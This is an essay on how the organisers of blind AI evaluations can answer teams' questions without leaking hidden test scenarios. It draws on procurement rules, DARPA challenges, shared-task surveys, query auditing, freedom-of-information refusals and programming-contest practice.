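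DARPA issued this solicitation as a broad agency announcement, a type of call for research proposals, and cited other sections of the FAR, so the sealed-bidding rules did not apply. Following them would still have helped with the inconsistencies in the solicitation's text. For example, a company could have asked whether the Phase 2 delegation target was 80% or 85%. DARPA's best response would have been to publish the answer and correct the solicitation, because a company that read only the original might have planned for the lower target.

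DARPA could answer such questions freely because it had little to hide at this stage. It had not yet chosen the evaluator, so the evaluator's scenarios presumably did not exist. If a bidder had asked whether any casualty would be a child, DARPA could have truthfully said that it did not know yet. Once CACI was writing scenarios for the programme, a public answer to the same question could have revealed part of the test. The pre-award list is therefore a good model for answering questions about rules and schedules, but it does not show how to handle questions about the test's content.

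### Secrets in procurement

Procurement officials keep some information from every bidder, such as the government's own estimate of what a contract should cost. Under the FAR's *5.401 General*, officials who collect information from outside the government to prepare an estimate must not publicise that information or discuss it with potential contractors. The overhaul removed the whole subpart containing this rule, which the FAR Council grouped with provisions it described as duplicative, obsolete or no longer necessary.

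Another GAO decision excerpted by Wifcon concerns hints about hidden numbers. In 2014, Bannum complained that an agency had told its rival, Dismas, that its "proposed pricing is high", but had told Bannum nothing about its own price. Bannum had averaged rates from other contracts to put the government's estimate at about $12.4 million, and believed that both companies' prices were below it. The actual estimate was about $11.4 million, and Dismas's initial price was above it. GAO saw nothing improper in the hint. Agencies could tell a company that its price looked high compared with others, and they could vary their comments because the companies' proposals had different problems.

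The hint may help the government as a buyer, because Dismas might respond by lowering its price. The equivalent in a blind test would be telling one team after the dry run that its system evacuates too few casualties. If the evaluator reuses the same scenarios, the team can raise its score by evacuating more people, but its system may then make worse decisions in other scenarios.

Procurement and blind AI evaluation differ most in what the hidden information is for. A company can understand the work it is bidding for without knowing the government's estimate. The government has to tell it everything it does need to know, and the new *FAR Overhaul* text for Part 14 requires a clear, accurate and complete description of the requirements. The buyer gets what it asked for if a company tailors its bid closely to that description, whereas a team that tailors its system to an evaluation's hidden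 scenarios defeats the purpose of hiding them.

### Which rules an evaluator can copy

| Procurement rule | Use in a blind evaluation |
|---|---|
| One authorised contact | Copy it, and give that person every earlier answer |
| Questions and answers in writing | Copy it |
| The same answer to every bidder | Copy it for answers that do not depend on the scenarios |
| No name attached to a question | Copy it, but reword questions that reveal a design |
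| A formal amendment when requirements change | Copy it for the evaluation rules and the interface |
| A private answer to a confidential question | Allow it only if the answer would be the same with different scenarios |
| Full disclosure of whatever bidders need | Limit it to rules, interfaces, scoring and schedules |

The last rule causes the most trouble if an evaluator copies it without this limit. A team could reasonably argue that it needs to know about child casualties to prepare its system. Under the logic of section 14.208, the evaluator would then have to tell every team, which would treat them equally but reveal that part of the test.

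A private answer carries a different risk, because it leaks test content and gives one team an advantage. Suppose a team has built a special component for treating children and asks in confidence whether the test will use it. A buyer following the FAR exception might answer only that team, to protect its strategy. An evaluator can instead keep the question confidential by declining to answer it and not circulating it.

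Procurement and blind evaluation also need different remedies for accidental disclosures. If an official accidentally tells one bidder something useful, the official can usually fix this by telling every bidder and allowing more time. An evaluator who accidentally tells one team about a scenario should first try to replace that scenario, because this can restore both equality and secrecy. If there is no spare, telling the other teams will at least make the comparison fairer. But if the test has a pass mark, the hint may still let a team pass that should have failed.

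Evaluators who copy the rules will not get their enforcement, either. The complaints to GAO came from companies that thought a rival had received better treatment. If an evaluator leaks the same scenario to every team, all their scores may rise, and no team has much reason to complain. The leak harms those who later rely on the scores, such as a military medical service deciding whether to use the system, and they will probably never see the correspondence. The organisation that pays for the evaluation therefore has to check the answers for leaks itself or appoint someone independent of the teams to do so.

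## Should every answer go to every team?

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, every team could read the answer to any team's question, much as bidders can when a government buyer answers questions. The teams' robots had to explore tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves, and report where they found objects such as backpacks, phones and dummies of survivors. Some teams built real robots, and others wrote software for simulated ones. DARPA kept the layout of each course and the position of each object hidden from the teams.

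### The forum and the official answers

Teams posted questions on a shared forum, and DARPA's staff replied there. These replies were provisional, and DARPA's official *Questions and Answers* (2021) overrode them. By its thirteenth revision, the document had 245 numbered entries, without the names of the teams that asked.

This arrangement let staff reply quickly while DARPA kept the right to correct them. But the official answers sometimes came too late to be useful. The answer saying that a robot that failed its inspection could try again on 19 August 2019 is dated 13 November, and several answers about the final event of September 2021 are dated 1 November. Teams presumably relied on the provisional replies in these cases, so a mistake on the forum could have misled them before DARPA corrected it.

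DARPA also tried to stop teams from getting the same information in other ways. Its *Final Event Operations Guide* (2021) forbade them to contact the venue, a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, about the challenge or the site, and required them to ask on the forum instead. But a DARPA representative was always available in the teams' building to answer questions in person, and the guide has no procedure for sharing those answers with the other teams.

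The deciding round raised a different problem. The eight teams competed one after another on the same day, so a hint about the course could give later teams an advantage. DARPA isolated the crews of the first four teams, without phones, until 4 p.m., and then isolated the last two crews until their runs. An evaluator that tests systems in turn needs to be equally careful with its own answers, because once the first team has run, a reply sent to everyone helps only the teams that haven't.

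### What DARPA told everyone about the courses

DARPA gave away a good deal about the courses, but it also refused some fairly similar requests:

| What a team asked | DARPA's reply |
|---|---|
| How wide are the doorways? (urban course, 2020) | Up to half the course might be closed to robots that could not use passages about a metre high or wide. Up to 10% of the objects might lie behind tighter ones. |
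| Will "Watch Your Step" stickers mark all the staircases? (urban course, 2020) | Yes, on each floor, for stairs in play that connect levels |
| What size are the stairs, and will they have stickers? (final, 2021) | Declined |
| Can we have a box showing the limits of the course? | Declined |
| Which Wi-Fi channel will the phones use? | Declined |
| Will a practice world also be a competition world? (simulated caves, 2020) | Yes, one of the three, with the objects moved |
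| When will you release models of the real courses? | Not until after each event |

The reply about doorways revealed the most. It showed a team with a wide robot that it might lose half the course, and that narrowing the robot further to fit the tightest gaps, of 0.7 metres, would gain it at most a tenth of the objects. This is a design leak, but probably a deliberate one, since DARPA wanted robots that could get through doorways.

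The reply about practice worlds is closer to an item leak, because any team could tune its software to the map of that world. Although DARPA moved the objects, a good score in that world is weaker evidence that the software can explore somewhere new. Every team had the same opportunity, so the ranking was not obviously unfair.

The clearest benefit of broadcasting came from questions that exposed mistakes. One participant noticed that a table of positions in the draft rules and the accompanying diagram used opposite directions for one axis. DARPA agreed and promised to correct this in the next release. If it had told only the participant who asked, other teams might have aligned their robots with the wrong coordinates and reported objects in the wrong places. Correcting the table for everyone did not reveal where the objects were.

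### Webinars, forum threads and mailing lists

NIST's evaluation of generative AI began with a text pilot in which "generator" teams tried to produce writing that looked human and "discriminator" teams tried to detect it. NIST (2024) planned to hold a webinar after registration closed to answer questions from the teams and the wider community, and said it would update its public list of questions and answers based on what people asked.

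In a webinar, everyone present hears the answer at once and can ask a follow-up. A team that misses the webinar depends on someone writing the answer down. The presenter has only a few seconds to notice that a reply would reveal something about the test data. NIST forbids participants from examining that data by hand, but a careless answer could tell them some of what they would have found, without anyone breaking the rule.

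Sending an answer to every team is also less neutral when the teams work against each other. Suppose a discriminator team asks what style of writing the generator teams have submitted. If NIST sends the answer to everyone, the generator teams learn which style the discriminator teams are preparing for.

The organisers of OpenKBP, a 2020 contest in radiotherapy planning, combined public and private replies. A participant asked on the contest's forum how many models each team could submit and whether everyone would see the scores immediately (siriwillems, 2020, *Evaluation Test Set*). The organisers replied in the thread that only a team's last submission would count and that nobody would see test scores until the contest closed. They explained that even a rival's score would give a team some statistics about the test data, which it could use for tuning.

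Another participant objected that teams would not know whether their files were in the right format. The organisers promised to contact each team whose submission was invalid. They also promised to cover all these concerns in an announcement the next day, so teams that had not followed the thread would still learn the rules.

Language technology researchers hold many contests of this kind, which they call shared tasks. Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, analysed 167 responses to a survey they ran in 2017. In earlier work on the ethics of shared tasks, they had listed eight potential problems, including that organisers who enter their own contest may know the test data better than their rivals do.

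About 60% of respondents leaned towards letting organisers compete and 40% leaned against. Some of the objectors said that organisers know too much about the data. Participants also complained about organisers who did not reply to queries or who changed the scoring metric partway through.

In Parra Escartín and colleagues' survey, about 84% of respondents leaned towards finding a participants' mailing list useful. The question was about teams sharing techniques with each other, and most of the comments from people who disliked the idea were about giving tips to competitors, so the result shouldn't be read as support for broadcasting organisers' answers. The survey is evidence that participants care about unequal knowledge, but it didn't ask about private answers from organisers or measure their effect on scores.

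### A contest that answers in private

Destination Imagination, a contest for students, keeps most of its answers private. According to its *2025-26 Team Challenge Clarifications*, each team could ask up to ten questions about its challenge, one at a time, until 31 January 2026. Staff sent each answer only to the team that asked. If a problem concerned every team, staff published a clarification, which overrode any private one.

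Keeping a team's question private lets students describe their ideas freely. In *Clarifications*, a help page for teams, Destination Imagination promises not to show these details to other teams, although a public clarification may reveal some ideas when many teams ask similar questions. Staff will not confirm that a particular solution is valid, because even a careful description may leave out something important. The judges decide when they see the solution itself.

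Private answers are safer here than in a blind evaluation because the teams already have the challenge they must solve, so an answer can't reveal hidden scenarios. A private answer can still give one team a better understanding of the rules, while another team with the same doubt has to guess if it doesn't ask. An AI evaluator could reasonably borrow the rule that public answers override private ones, and the practice of refusing to approve a design from its description.

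### What broadcasting costs

The main drawback of broadcasting is that every team learns from every other team's questions. Suppose eight teams may each ask ten yes-or-no questions about the content of a hidden test with 100 independent probes. If the evaluator answers privately and the teams don't compare notes, each team learns at most ten bits. If the evaluator broadcasts the answers, each team can learn up to 80. Under the counting bound, this widens the 95% margin on a team's score from 0.23 to 0.54.

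Teams would probably ask many of the same questions, so the real total would be lower. But Destination Imagination's limit of ten questions per team would restrict what each team learns only if the answers stayed private. An evaluator that sends every answer to every team therefore needs to limit the total number of content questions it answers.

Teams may also avoid asking questions to protect their methods. In the Subterranean Challenge, the published questions revealed quite a lot about the teams' designs. One team asked how to transport its helium-filled robots without deflating them. Another described a trolley that a robot would tow 50 to 100 metres into the tunnel and leave there to extend the radio network.

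These teams asked anyway, and one participant even posted a long account of its sensor problems and plans and invited other teams to comment. It had a good reason to be open, because it wanted DARPA to approve new simulated vehicles, and DARPA made approved vehicles available to everyone. But the published questions don't show how many others the teams kept to themselves.

Rewording a question can hide the asker's design, but the answer may then not address what the team asked. Reusing an old answer can cause the same problem. One team in the Subterranean Challenge asked whether to send empty updates or resend old pieces of the map when its robots were out of contact and it had no new map data. DARPA referred it to an earlier reply, which said that updates without much new information might be acceptable. That may have meant that either choice was fine, but the team had to work this out for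 itself.

DARPA handled another question better. A team asked whether it could keep a confidence threshold it had adjusted after an earlier run on the same course. DARPA published general guidelines, under which it was more likely to allow a change that would help on any course than one that helped on a specific course. It then said that teams could adjust the threshold. Other teams could apply the guidelines to their own systems, and the team that asked knew what it was allowed to do.

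An evaluator that rewords a question can privately check with the asker that the answer solves the problem. If the asker needs more explanation, the evaluator should add it to the public answer too.

### Rankings and pass marks

Suppose two teams would each score 60% without help, the pass mark is 65%, and a hint about the hidden scenarios adds 6 points to the score of any team that hears it.

| What the evaluator does | Team A | Team B | Ranking | Pass mark |
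|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no hint | 60% | 60% | Correctly tied | Both correctly fail |
| Tells only Team A | 66% | 60% | A wrongly leads by 6 points | A wrongly passes |
| Tells both teams | 66% | 66% | Correctly tied | Both wrongly pass |

For a ranking, sending an answer to every team is much better than answering one team privately, but the scores will still show a false gap if one team makes better use of the hint. In the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 81% of respondents agreed that groups with more staff and computing power have an unfair advantage, and a hint sent to every team could increase that advantage.

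If teams are judged against a pass mark, broadcasting the hint is the worst of the three choices, because two teams wrongly pass instead of one. Answering privately still lets one team wrongly pass, so the evaluator should not give either team the hint.

The conclusion changes if the answer explains a rule. Suppose both systems deserve 66%, but each team has misunderstood whether its system may keep memory between scenarios, which lowers its system's score by 6 points. If the evaluator explains the rule to both teams, both correctly pass. If it explains the rule only to Team A, Team B fails a test it should have passed. So the evaluator should send answers about the rules to every team, whether it is ranking them or applying a pass mark.

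Answers about scoring are harder to classify. They reveal nothing about particular scenarios, but a team may use them to raise its score without making its system more useful. About two thirds of the survey's respondents said they tended to tune their systems to a contest's metric rather than to the real application, and 40% said they always did. Even so, 85% strongly agreed that organisers should state the metric when they announce the task. Publishing the metric to everyone is probably still the best policy, because otherwise only some teams will guess it correctly. The evaluator needs a better metric if tuning to the current one produces bad systems.

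DARPA used the Subterranean Challenge mainly to rank teams and based the final order only on the last round, so it could safely tell every team about doorways and stickers. In the Moment had fixed delegation targets, which left its evaluators less free to share answers with every team.

### When one team can have its own answer

A private reply is defensible when it fixes a problem that only one team has and reveals nothing about the test, because the other teams lose nothing by not seeing it. In the Subterranean Challenge, one team's software got stuck while launching on the simulation server. DARPA pointed to the public instructions and gave an email address for individual help. Organisations that don't know who may sign NIST's data agreement can write to NIST with their details.

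Sometimes evaluators should announce a rule to everyone but work out the arrangements privately with each team. A team with flying robots asked DARPA to waive the emergency-stop check before each run, because the check took a long time and the team might refit the propellers incorrectly afterwards. DARPA told everyone that the check was compulsory for any mobile robot over half a kilogram. It then offered to work out with each team what its robots needed and when to check them.

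The evaluator has to find the cause of a problem before it decides who should get the explanation. Suppose a triage server rejects a team's action. If the team has installed an outdated library, an engineer can tell that team alone. If the server itself has a bug, every team needs to know, even if only one has noticed. And if the server rejected the action because the casualty had already died in that scenario, the explanation would reveal part of the test, so the engineer should not give it to anyone.

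## Should questions be collected and answered in batches?

An evaluator that answers each question as it arrives has to judge every reply without knowing what the teams will ask next. If it instead collects questions until a set date and answers them together, it can compare the draft answers before any team sees them, and no team can use one answer to choose its next question until the next batch. But teams wait longer, and some will build the wrong thing while they wait.

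### The procedure

A full version has six steps:

1. The evaluator announces an opening date, a closing date and a release date, much as a government buyer sets a last date for bidders' questions.
2. Teams send their questions in writing to one address.
3. After the closing date, staff merge duplicates and draft the answers. It helps if the drafters have not seen the hidden test, because an answer that they can write from the published rules alone cannot depend on it.
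4. Someone who knows the hidden test reads all the drafts together, alongside every earlier answer.
5. The evaluator sends the approved answers to every team at the same time.
6. Throughout, teams can report urgent faults by a separate route.

The main safeguard in batching is that a reviewer reads the draft answers together. In the invented example, the answers to two questions together revealed a flood. If both questions had arrived in the same batch, a reviewer would have had the drafts side by side. If they had arrived in different batches, the reviewer would have caught the problem only by rereading the old answers.

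### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, automated systems competed to find and repair security flaws in unfamiliar programs without human help. DARPA called these programs challenge sets and kept new ones secret until each event. It held two rehearsals, followed by a qualifying event in June 2015 with more than 100 challenge sets and a final between seven teams in August 2016.

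Competitors emailed their questions to one address, and DARPA published the answers in its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016). According to the FAQ's change table, DARPA added questions 11–33 on 17 December 2013 and questions 34–56 a week later. Many of these questions probably came from the meetings DARPA had scheduled with prospective competitors earlier that month, since one asker quotes a DARPA speaker. On 29 August 2014, DARPA added nine more answers and announced the update on the competitors' website.

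The groups became smaller as the final approached. Between 3 June and 3 August 2016, DARPA added 15 entries on ten different dates, so a team could often read an answer and ask a follow-up within days. The change table gives only publication dates, so it doesn't show how long teams had waited. DARPA published answers in groups but set no closing dates for ordinary questions, so it did not follow the full batching procedure.

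DARPA came closer to batching when it wanted comments on the rules. It published a draft scoring method in December 2013, took comments until 14 February 2014 and released the final method on 10 March. Unlike the draft, the final version specified how much larger or slower a repaired program could be before it lost points. When a competitor later asked for periodic updates to the scoring, DARPA refused because everyone had already had an equal chance to contribute.

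In March 2016, DARPA described how it answered competitors' questions. It released every answer to all competitors at the same time and would not publish a question whose wording gave away a competitor's method. It tested many answers repeatedly before releasing them, because a team might change its design if DARPA later withdrew an answer. Each answer also needed approval for public release. These checks were for fairness and accuracy, and DARPA did not mention checking what several answers would reveal together.

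Three of DARPA's answers show how answers can reveal more together than separately. On 25 March 2016, DARPA told teams that at most 30 challenge sets would be active in any round. On 19 May it set a minimum of 40 rounds, and on 28 June it promised to plan at least ten rounds for each challenge set. A 40-round final could therefore include at most 120 challenge sets (30 × 40 ÷ 10). DARPA probably didn't mind teams knowing this, since they needed to plan their computing. But someone who considered only the June answer could easily have missed that it let teams calculate this limit.

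### What DARPA refused or postponed

In the main FAQ, DARPA declined to give a formal definition of a software flaw, the total scores of the leading teams in the first rehearsal, or more detailed specifications of the challenge programs. It also refused to share the code that measured performance, because it knew of no way to protect its integrity from competitors who had studied it. Before the final, DARPA declined to identify each opponent's system or to give teams' systems advance notice of when a challenge set would be removed.

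DARPA did answer some content questions. One team asked whether the final would include three features that had caused its system trouble in the qualifier, such as programs that run several processes at once. DARPA told everyone that it would, and pointed to the public guidelines for the people writing the programs. This was a design leak, and publishing the question also revealed a weakness in one team's system to its rivals.

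DARPA postponed its answer to another content question. Before the qualifier, it announced that a few challenge sets were only diagnostic and would not count towards the ranking. Teams could have ignored these sets if DARPA had named them, so it published an encrypted list on 2 June 2015, the day before the event, and released the key in October. Anyone could then decrypt the list and check that DARPA had chosen the five excluded sets before it had any scores. An evaluator could do the same with other answers that teams want for fairness but do not need to build their systems.

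### Questions during live events

During rehearsals, the qualifier and the finalists' trials, staff posted short replies in DARPA's *Event FAQ* and later copied them into the main FAQ. At 11 p.m. Pacific time on the night before the final, DARPA closed the main FAQ and began posting all new answers in the *Event FAQ*.

Quick replies were useful in the qualifier, which lasted only 24 hours, but DARPA made a serious mistake in one of them, giving teams the wrong name for the place where they had to upload their work. DARPA crossed out the entry without deleting it, posted the correct name and told all teams to check where they had sent their files.

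The trials exposed faults in DARPA's own system. For example, it wrongly accepted some badly formed network-filter files, and DARPA told competitors after fixing the problem. DARPA's policy was to diagnose bugs without help from competitors, because a team that helped would learn more about the system than its rivals. However, a team whose bad file was accepted might have believed the file was fine until DARPA announced the fault. An evaluator can reduce this risk by immediately telling all teams that a fault exists, then explaining it once staff understand the cause.

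Another question during the trials was "Did we just get a perfect scorecard?" DARPA replied on the public page that at least one team had completed all the required and suggested trials as of 17 March 2016. DARPA didn't name the team, but the other finalists could learn from the reply that a rival was ready. A finalist who knew which team had just had its session could perhaps guess who had asked. DARPA was already sending each team a report on its own trials, and the answer would have been better placed there.

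The reply probably did little harm, because DARPA gave finalists the trial programs beforehand and used the trials to check that their systems were ready. On a hidden test, the same reply would have given every team a rival's score. If the evaluator had held it until all the sessions were over, teams at least couldn't have used its timing to work out who had asked.

The urgent route should therefore be narrow. A fault qualifies if it stops a team from taking part or corrupts its results, and if staff can explain it without revealing anything about the hidden test. A question about child casualties is a content question, so it doesn't qualify even if a team asks it the night before the evaluation.

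### What batching prevents

Batching does not limit how much the answers reveal. Suppose a hidden test uses one of 1,024 possible settings, and a team has the full list. If the team asks yes-or-no questions one at a time, each answer can halve the number of settings left, so ten questions are enough to identify the one in use. The team could also identify it by numbering the settings from 0 to 1,023 in binary and asking for all ten digits in one batch. The counting bound gives the same margin in both cases.

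In practice, few evaluators would answer a question like "Is the setting one of these 512?" Natural questions tend to depend on earlier answers. A team might ask whether the scenario is on land or water, then whether it involves a ship or a flood, then whether the ship is on fire or has hit something. If every branch divides in two like this, a team that asks one question at a time can distinguish eight scenarios with three questions. In a single batch it would need seven, because it must ask about every branch before it knows which ones matter. With ten levels, it would need ten questions one at a time or 1,023 in a batch. A reviewer could also more easily recognise what the team was doing from a whole list of such questions.

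This protection weakens with every extra batch, because the team can read the answers and plan its next set of questions.

### Why scores need more care

The benefit of fixing questions in advance is clearest when the answers are scores. *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (2016) gives the example of a competition's public leaderboard, where a team can submit a system, see its score, change the system and submit again. Each submission is in effect a question about the test data, and the team chooses each new one in light of earlier answers.

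*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) gives the rates at which the error grows. Here k is the number of scores a team asks for, n is the number of independent test items, and the error is the largest gap between a reported score and the true average. The last column ignores constants, so it shows how the cases compare but does not predict the error in a real test.

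| Questions and answers | Error grows as | k = 100, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, plain averages | √(log k / n) | 0.07 |
| Chosen adaptively, plain averages | √(k / n) | 0.32 |
| Chosen adaptively, averages with random noise added | √(√(k log k) / n) | 0.15 |

The middle row is a worst case. It can arise when a team with no ability submits 99 systems, each of which picks between two options by an arbitrary fixed rule. On 1,000 probes, the luckiest system will score about 54%. Once the team has all 99 scores, it can reverse the answers of every system that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 99. The combined system scores about 60% on the same probes, but still only 50% on new ones.

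That trick needs only two batches, one for the 99 scores and another for the combined system. An evaluator that wants the full benefit of batching must therefore release scores once or use new probes each time. DARPA used new probes in the Cyber Grand Challenge. It mixed old and new programs in the second rehearsal but counted only the new ones towards the ranking, and it used only new programs to score the qualifier and the final.

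*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives a separate guarantee for questions that arrive in several rounds. *Making Progress Based on False Discoveries* (2022) proves that, whatever method the evaluator uses to answer, the number of test items it needs can grow with the square root of the number of rounds. At that rate, four batches would need twice as many items as one. However, the proof assumes batches of roughly 400 questions or more for an error of 0.05, so it does not apply directly to a programme in which teams ask a few dozen.

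This has little bearing on explanations of the rules. A score is partly luck, because it depends on which probes the evaluator drew, and a team can accumulate that luck by combining many scores. The answer to "May the system keep memory between scenarios?" would be the same for any draw, so it involves no luck. Content answers do depend on the draw, but they are not averages, and the counting bound is a better guide to the damage they can do.

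### The cost of waiting

The table below uses a hypothetical 90-day period, roughly the gap between In the Moment's planned dry run and final evaluation, and assumes staff need three days to review each batch.

| Questions close every | Average wait | Follow-up to a first-day question answered on | Releases in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 6.5 days | Day 17 | 12 |
| Two weeks | 10 days | Day 31 | 6 |
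| Four weeks | 17 days | Day 59 | 3 |

With four-week batches, a team that misunderstands its first answer may lose almost two thirds of the period before it gets a clear one. Weekly batches make this delay much shorter, but they give a team 11 chances to base new questions on earlier answers. On any of these schedules, the last answers come out on day 87, probably too late for a team to change anything.

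Teams with more staff can build two versions while they wait for an answer, so delay can also affect the ranking. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA took comments until 25 September 2015 on whether people could debug their systems during the final. On 27 May 2016, ten weeks before the event, it announced that they could not. DARPA had good reason to watch the trials before deciding, but for eight months teams had to guess how much work to put into automatic recovery.

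An evaluator can reduce the waiting by letting teams find some answers themselves. When competitors asked how network filters and slower programs would affect their scores, DARPA promised them access to a copy of the competition system, which it would withdraw before the final. In a triage evaluation, teams could use a practice server with its own scenarios to check whether it accepts their messages, instead of waiting for the next batch of answers.

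### Batching or a limit on questions?

Destination Imagination allows each team ten questions, whereas DARPA set no limit for the Cyber Grand Challenge, and its FAQ reached 186 entries. Unlike batching, a limit can cap the total information leaked, but not if the evaluator counts only questions, because one question can ask for several rulings. One Cyber Grand Challenge competitor sent a single question listing nine things a person might do during the qualifier, from restarting a server to finding a crash by hand. DARPA ruled on 11 actions in reply, and a limit on the number of questions would have counted the whole exchange as one.

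Those rulings explained the rules and revealed nothing about the hidden programs, so there was no reason to limit them. An evaluator that limits every kind of question will discourage teams from asking about ambiguous rules. It is better to limit only answers about content, and to measure each one by how many different replies were possible.

| | Batching | A limit on content answers |
|---|---|---|
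| Total leak | No cap | Capped |
| Follow-up questions | Only between batches | Possible until the limit runs out |
| Answers that reveal more together | Easier to notice | No easier to notice |
| Cost to teams | A longer wait for every answer | Some questions go unanswered |
| Likely way round it | Calling a content question urgent | Packing several questions into one |

Batching works well with a limit on the number of answers. Suppose an evaluator will answer only five yes-or-no content questions from all the teams combined. With 100 independent probes, this widens the 95% margin from 0.14 to 0.19, whether or not the evaluator batches the questions. If it answers them in order of arrival, the fastest teams will use up the allowance. If it collects them first, it can merge duplicates and choose the five that would help the most teams. It should choose before anyone looks up the answers,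 because otherwise the choice could reveal something about the test.

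## Which questions should an evaluator refuse, and does a refusal leak?

A refusal can reveal as much as an answer. Suppose a team asks whether any casualty in the hidden test will be a child. The evaluator sees no harm in answering "no" if there are no children, but says "no comment" if there are any. A team that knows or guesses this habit can read "no comment" as "yes".

Under the counting bound, this half-refusal leaks one bit, as much as a plain yes or no. It is also less fair than a plain answer, because a team that has dealt with the evaluator before will probably decode it, while a newcomer may take it literally.

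The evaluator can make a refusal less informative by sometimes refusing when the answer is "no". Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that the test includes children. The evaluator always refuses to say if it does, and refuses one time in five if it doesn't. After a refusal, the team should put the chance that the test includes children at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. A refusal carries no information only if the evaluator refuses equally often in both cases, and the simplest way to do that is to refuse every time.

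### Deciding without looking

The evaluator should decide which kinds of question to refuse before anyone checks the hidden test. If it refuses questions about casualties' ages, for example, it should refuse all of them, including those with unremarkable answers. Whoever decides needs only the question, the published rules and the earlier replies.

Answers to questions that look purely technical can also reveal what is in the test. Suppose the interface gives ages in whole years, and a team asks how it represents a six-month-old. An engineer who knows that the test has no infants might reply, "Don't worry about that", and so reveal that there are none. The evaluator should instead define the format for every age the interface allows (for example, recording an infant's age as 0) and publish it whether or not the test includes infants.

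### The same problem in databases

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim studied this problem for databases in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). They considered a database of private numbers about which people may ask for summaries, such as a total or a maximum. A program called an auditor refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal somebody's number. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an example with three people:

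1. Someone asks for the sum of the three numbers, and the auditor says 15.
2. The same person asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses.
3. The largest number can't be less than 5, because the average is 5. If it were 9, say, the auditor could have answered safely, since nobody could tell who had the 9 or how the other two people shared the remaining 6.
4. The answer would give people away only if the largest number were exactly 5. The refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5.

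A refusal can also leak information when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone pin one down to within about one unit. It refuses to give the sum of the first two. Any sum would have been safe to give unless both numbers were close to 0 or both were close to 100, so one of these must be true. The auditor then says that the second and third numbers add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. The auditor's mistake was ignoring its earlier refusal when it judged the next question.

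These leaks arise because the auditor looks at the private numbers before deciding whether to refuse. To prevent them, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim propose a "simulatable" auditor, meaning that an outsider could predict whether it will refuse from the questions and earlier answers alone. The outsider therefore learns nothing new about the numbers from a refusal.

A simulatable auditor refuses some harmless questions. Once it has given the sum of 15, it must refuse to give the maximum, because the three numbers could all be 5. If they are actually 1, 5 and 9, it withholds an answer that would have exposed nobody. An auditor that is not simulatable can be much worse. Kenthapadi reports in his doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, that an attacker could have used some earlier auditors of this kind to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

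Under the strict version of this rule, an evaluator refuses a question whenever some possible test would make the answer revealing. Most of the facts that teams want are yes-or-no facts, and Shmatikov points out that a count of such facts can always reveal them. For example, if a team asks how many of two features, burns and children, appear in the test, the answer might be "two", which reveals that both do. The evaluator therefore has to refuse every question of this type, and in practice it ends up refusing all content questions.

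Kenthapadi's thesis also gives a looser, probabilistic definition that allows partial compromise. The nearest equivalent in an evaluation is to allow a small, fixed number of answers about the test's content. If the evaluator chooses which questions to answer without looking at the test, refusing the others leaks nothing.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Freedom-of-information officers face the same difficulty. Under section 1(1)(a) of the UK's Freedom of Information Act, a public authority must tell a requester whether it holds the information they asked for. But the ICO, the UK regulator, recognises in *Part two* of its guidance that answering can sometimes disclose what an exemption protects. The authority may then "neither confirm nor deny" that it holds the information.

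Refusing to confirm or deny something works only if the authority does it consistently. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither confirm nor deny* (2017) describes an authority that first tells a requester it does not hold something, then later will neither confirm nor deny holding it. The requester may well conclude that the authority has since acquired it. An evaluator would make the same mistake if it told teams in March that no scenario included children, added a scenario that did in April, and began answering "no comment" in May.

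The Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *When to refuse to confirm or deny* requires authorities to give a "neither confirm nor deny" reply every time someone requests a certain type of information, whether or not they hold it. An evaluator can apply the same rule by refusing every question of a certain type, whatever the answer would be.

A fixed refusal protects little once the teams have learned the answer elsewhere. If a staff member has mentioned the child casualty at a conference, the evaluator needs to replace the scenario. The legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs describes a comparable case about Bolton NHS Foundation Trust, which confirmed that it held several reviews of its governance and management but would neither confirm nor deny holding one by PwC. The *Health Service Journal* had already published an article about the PwC review, and a tribunal rejected the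 argument that the trust was entitled to give that reply.

An evaluator can refuse content questions by default, provided it tells the teams before they join. This is the reverse of freedom-of-information law, under which an authority must disclose by default and justify each refusal.

### How programming contests reply

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, is closer to a blind evaluation. Contestants submit programs, and the organisers run them on secret test data. Under the IOI rules for 2026, a contestant must phrase a question about a task so that "yes" or "no" would be a clear answer. The scientific committee replies with one of four things:

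- "Yes"
- "No"
- "No Comment/Please refer to task statement"
- "Invalid Question", when a yes or no would not make sense

The committee generally answers yes or no only if it thinks the task statement is wrong, ambiguous or potentially confusing. It commonly says "no comment" if the answer follows from the statement, if finding the answer is part of the task, or if the contestant isn't supposed to know the answer.

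The rules' example of that last case is a task about a sequence of numbers. Unless it is stated or implied that the numbers are all different, contestants shouldn't assume either that they are or that they aren't. A contestant who asks will presumably get "no comment" whether or not the test data contain repeats. Under the rules, the contestant should then write a program that works in both cases. An evaluator could give triage teams the same instruction about child casualties.

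The wording of the third reply dates from 2024, when the organisers merged several answers into one, according to the IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2024). The minutes call this a simplification, and it also means that a contestant can't tell from the reply whether the statement contains the answer. The BOI, the equivalent contest for the Baltic region, likewise uses "no comment" in 2026 both for information the jury can't give and for questions the task description already answers.

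An AI evaluator shouldn't refuse a question that the published rules already answer. A programming contest has a reason to refuse, since reading the statement carefully is one of the skills it tests, but a triage evaluation isn't meant to measure how well engineers read the rules. The evaluator should tell the team which page has the answer. This leaks nothing, because anyone with the published rules could have predicted the reply.

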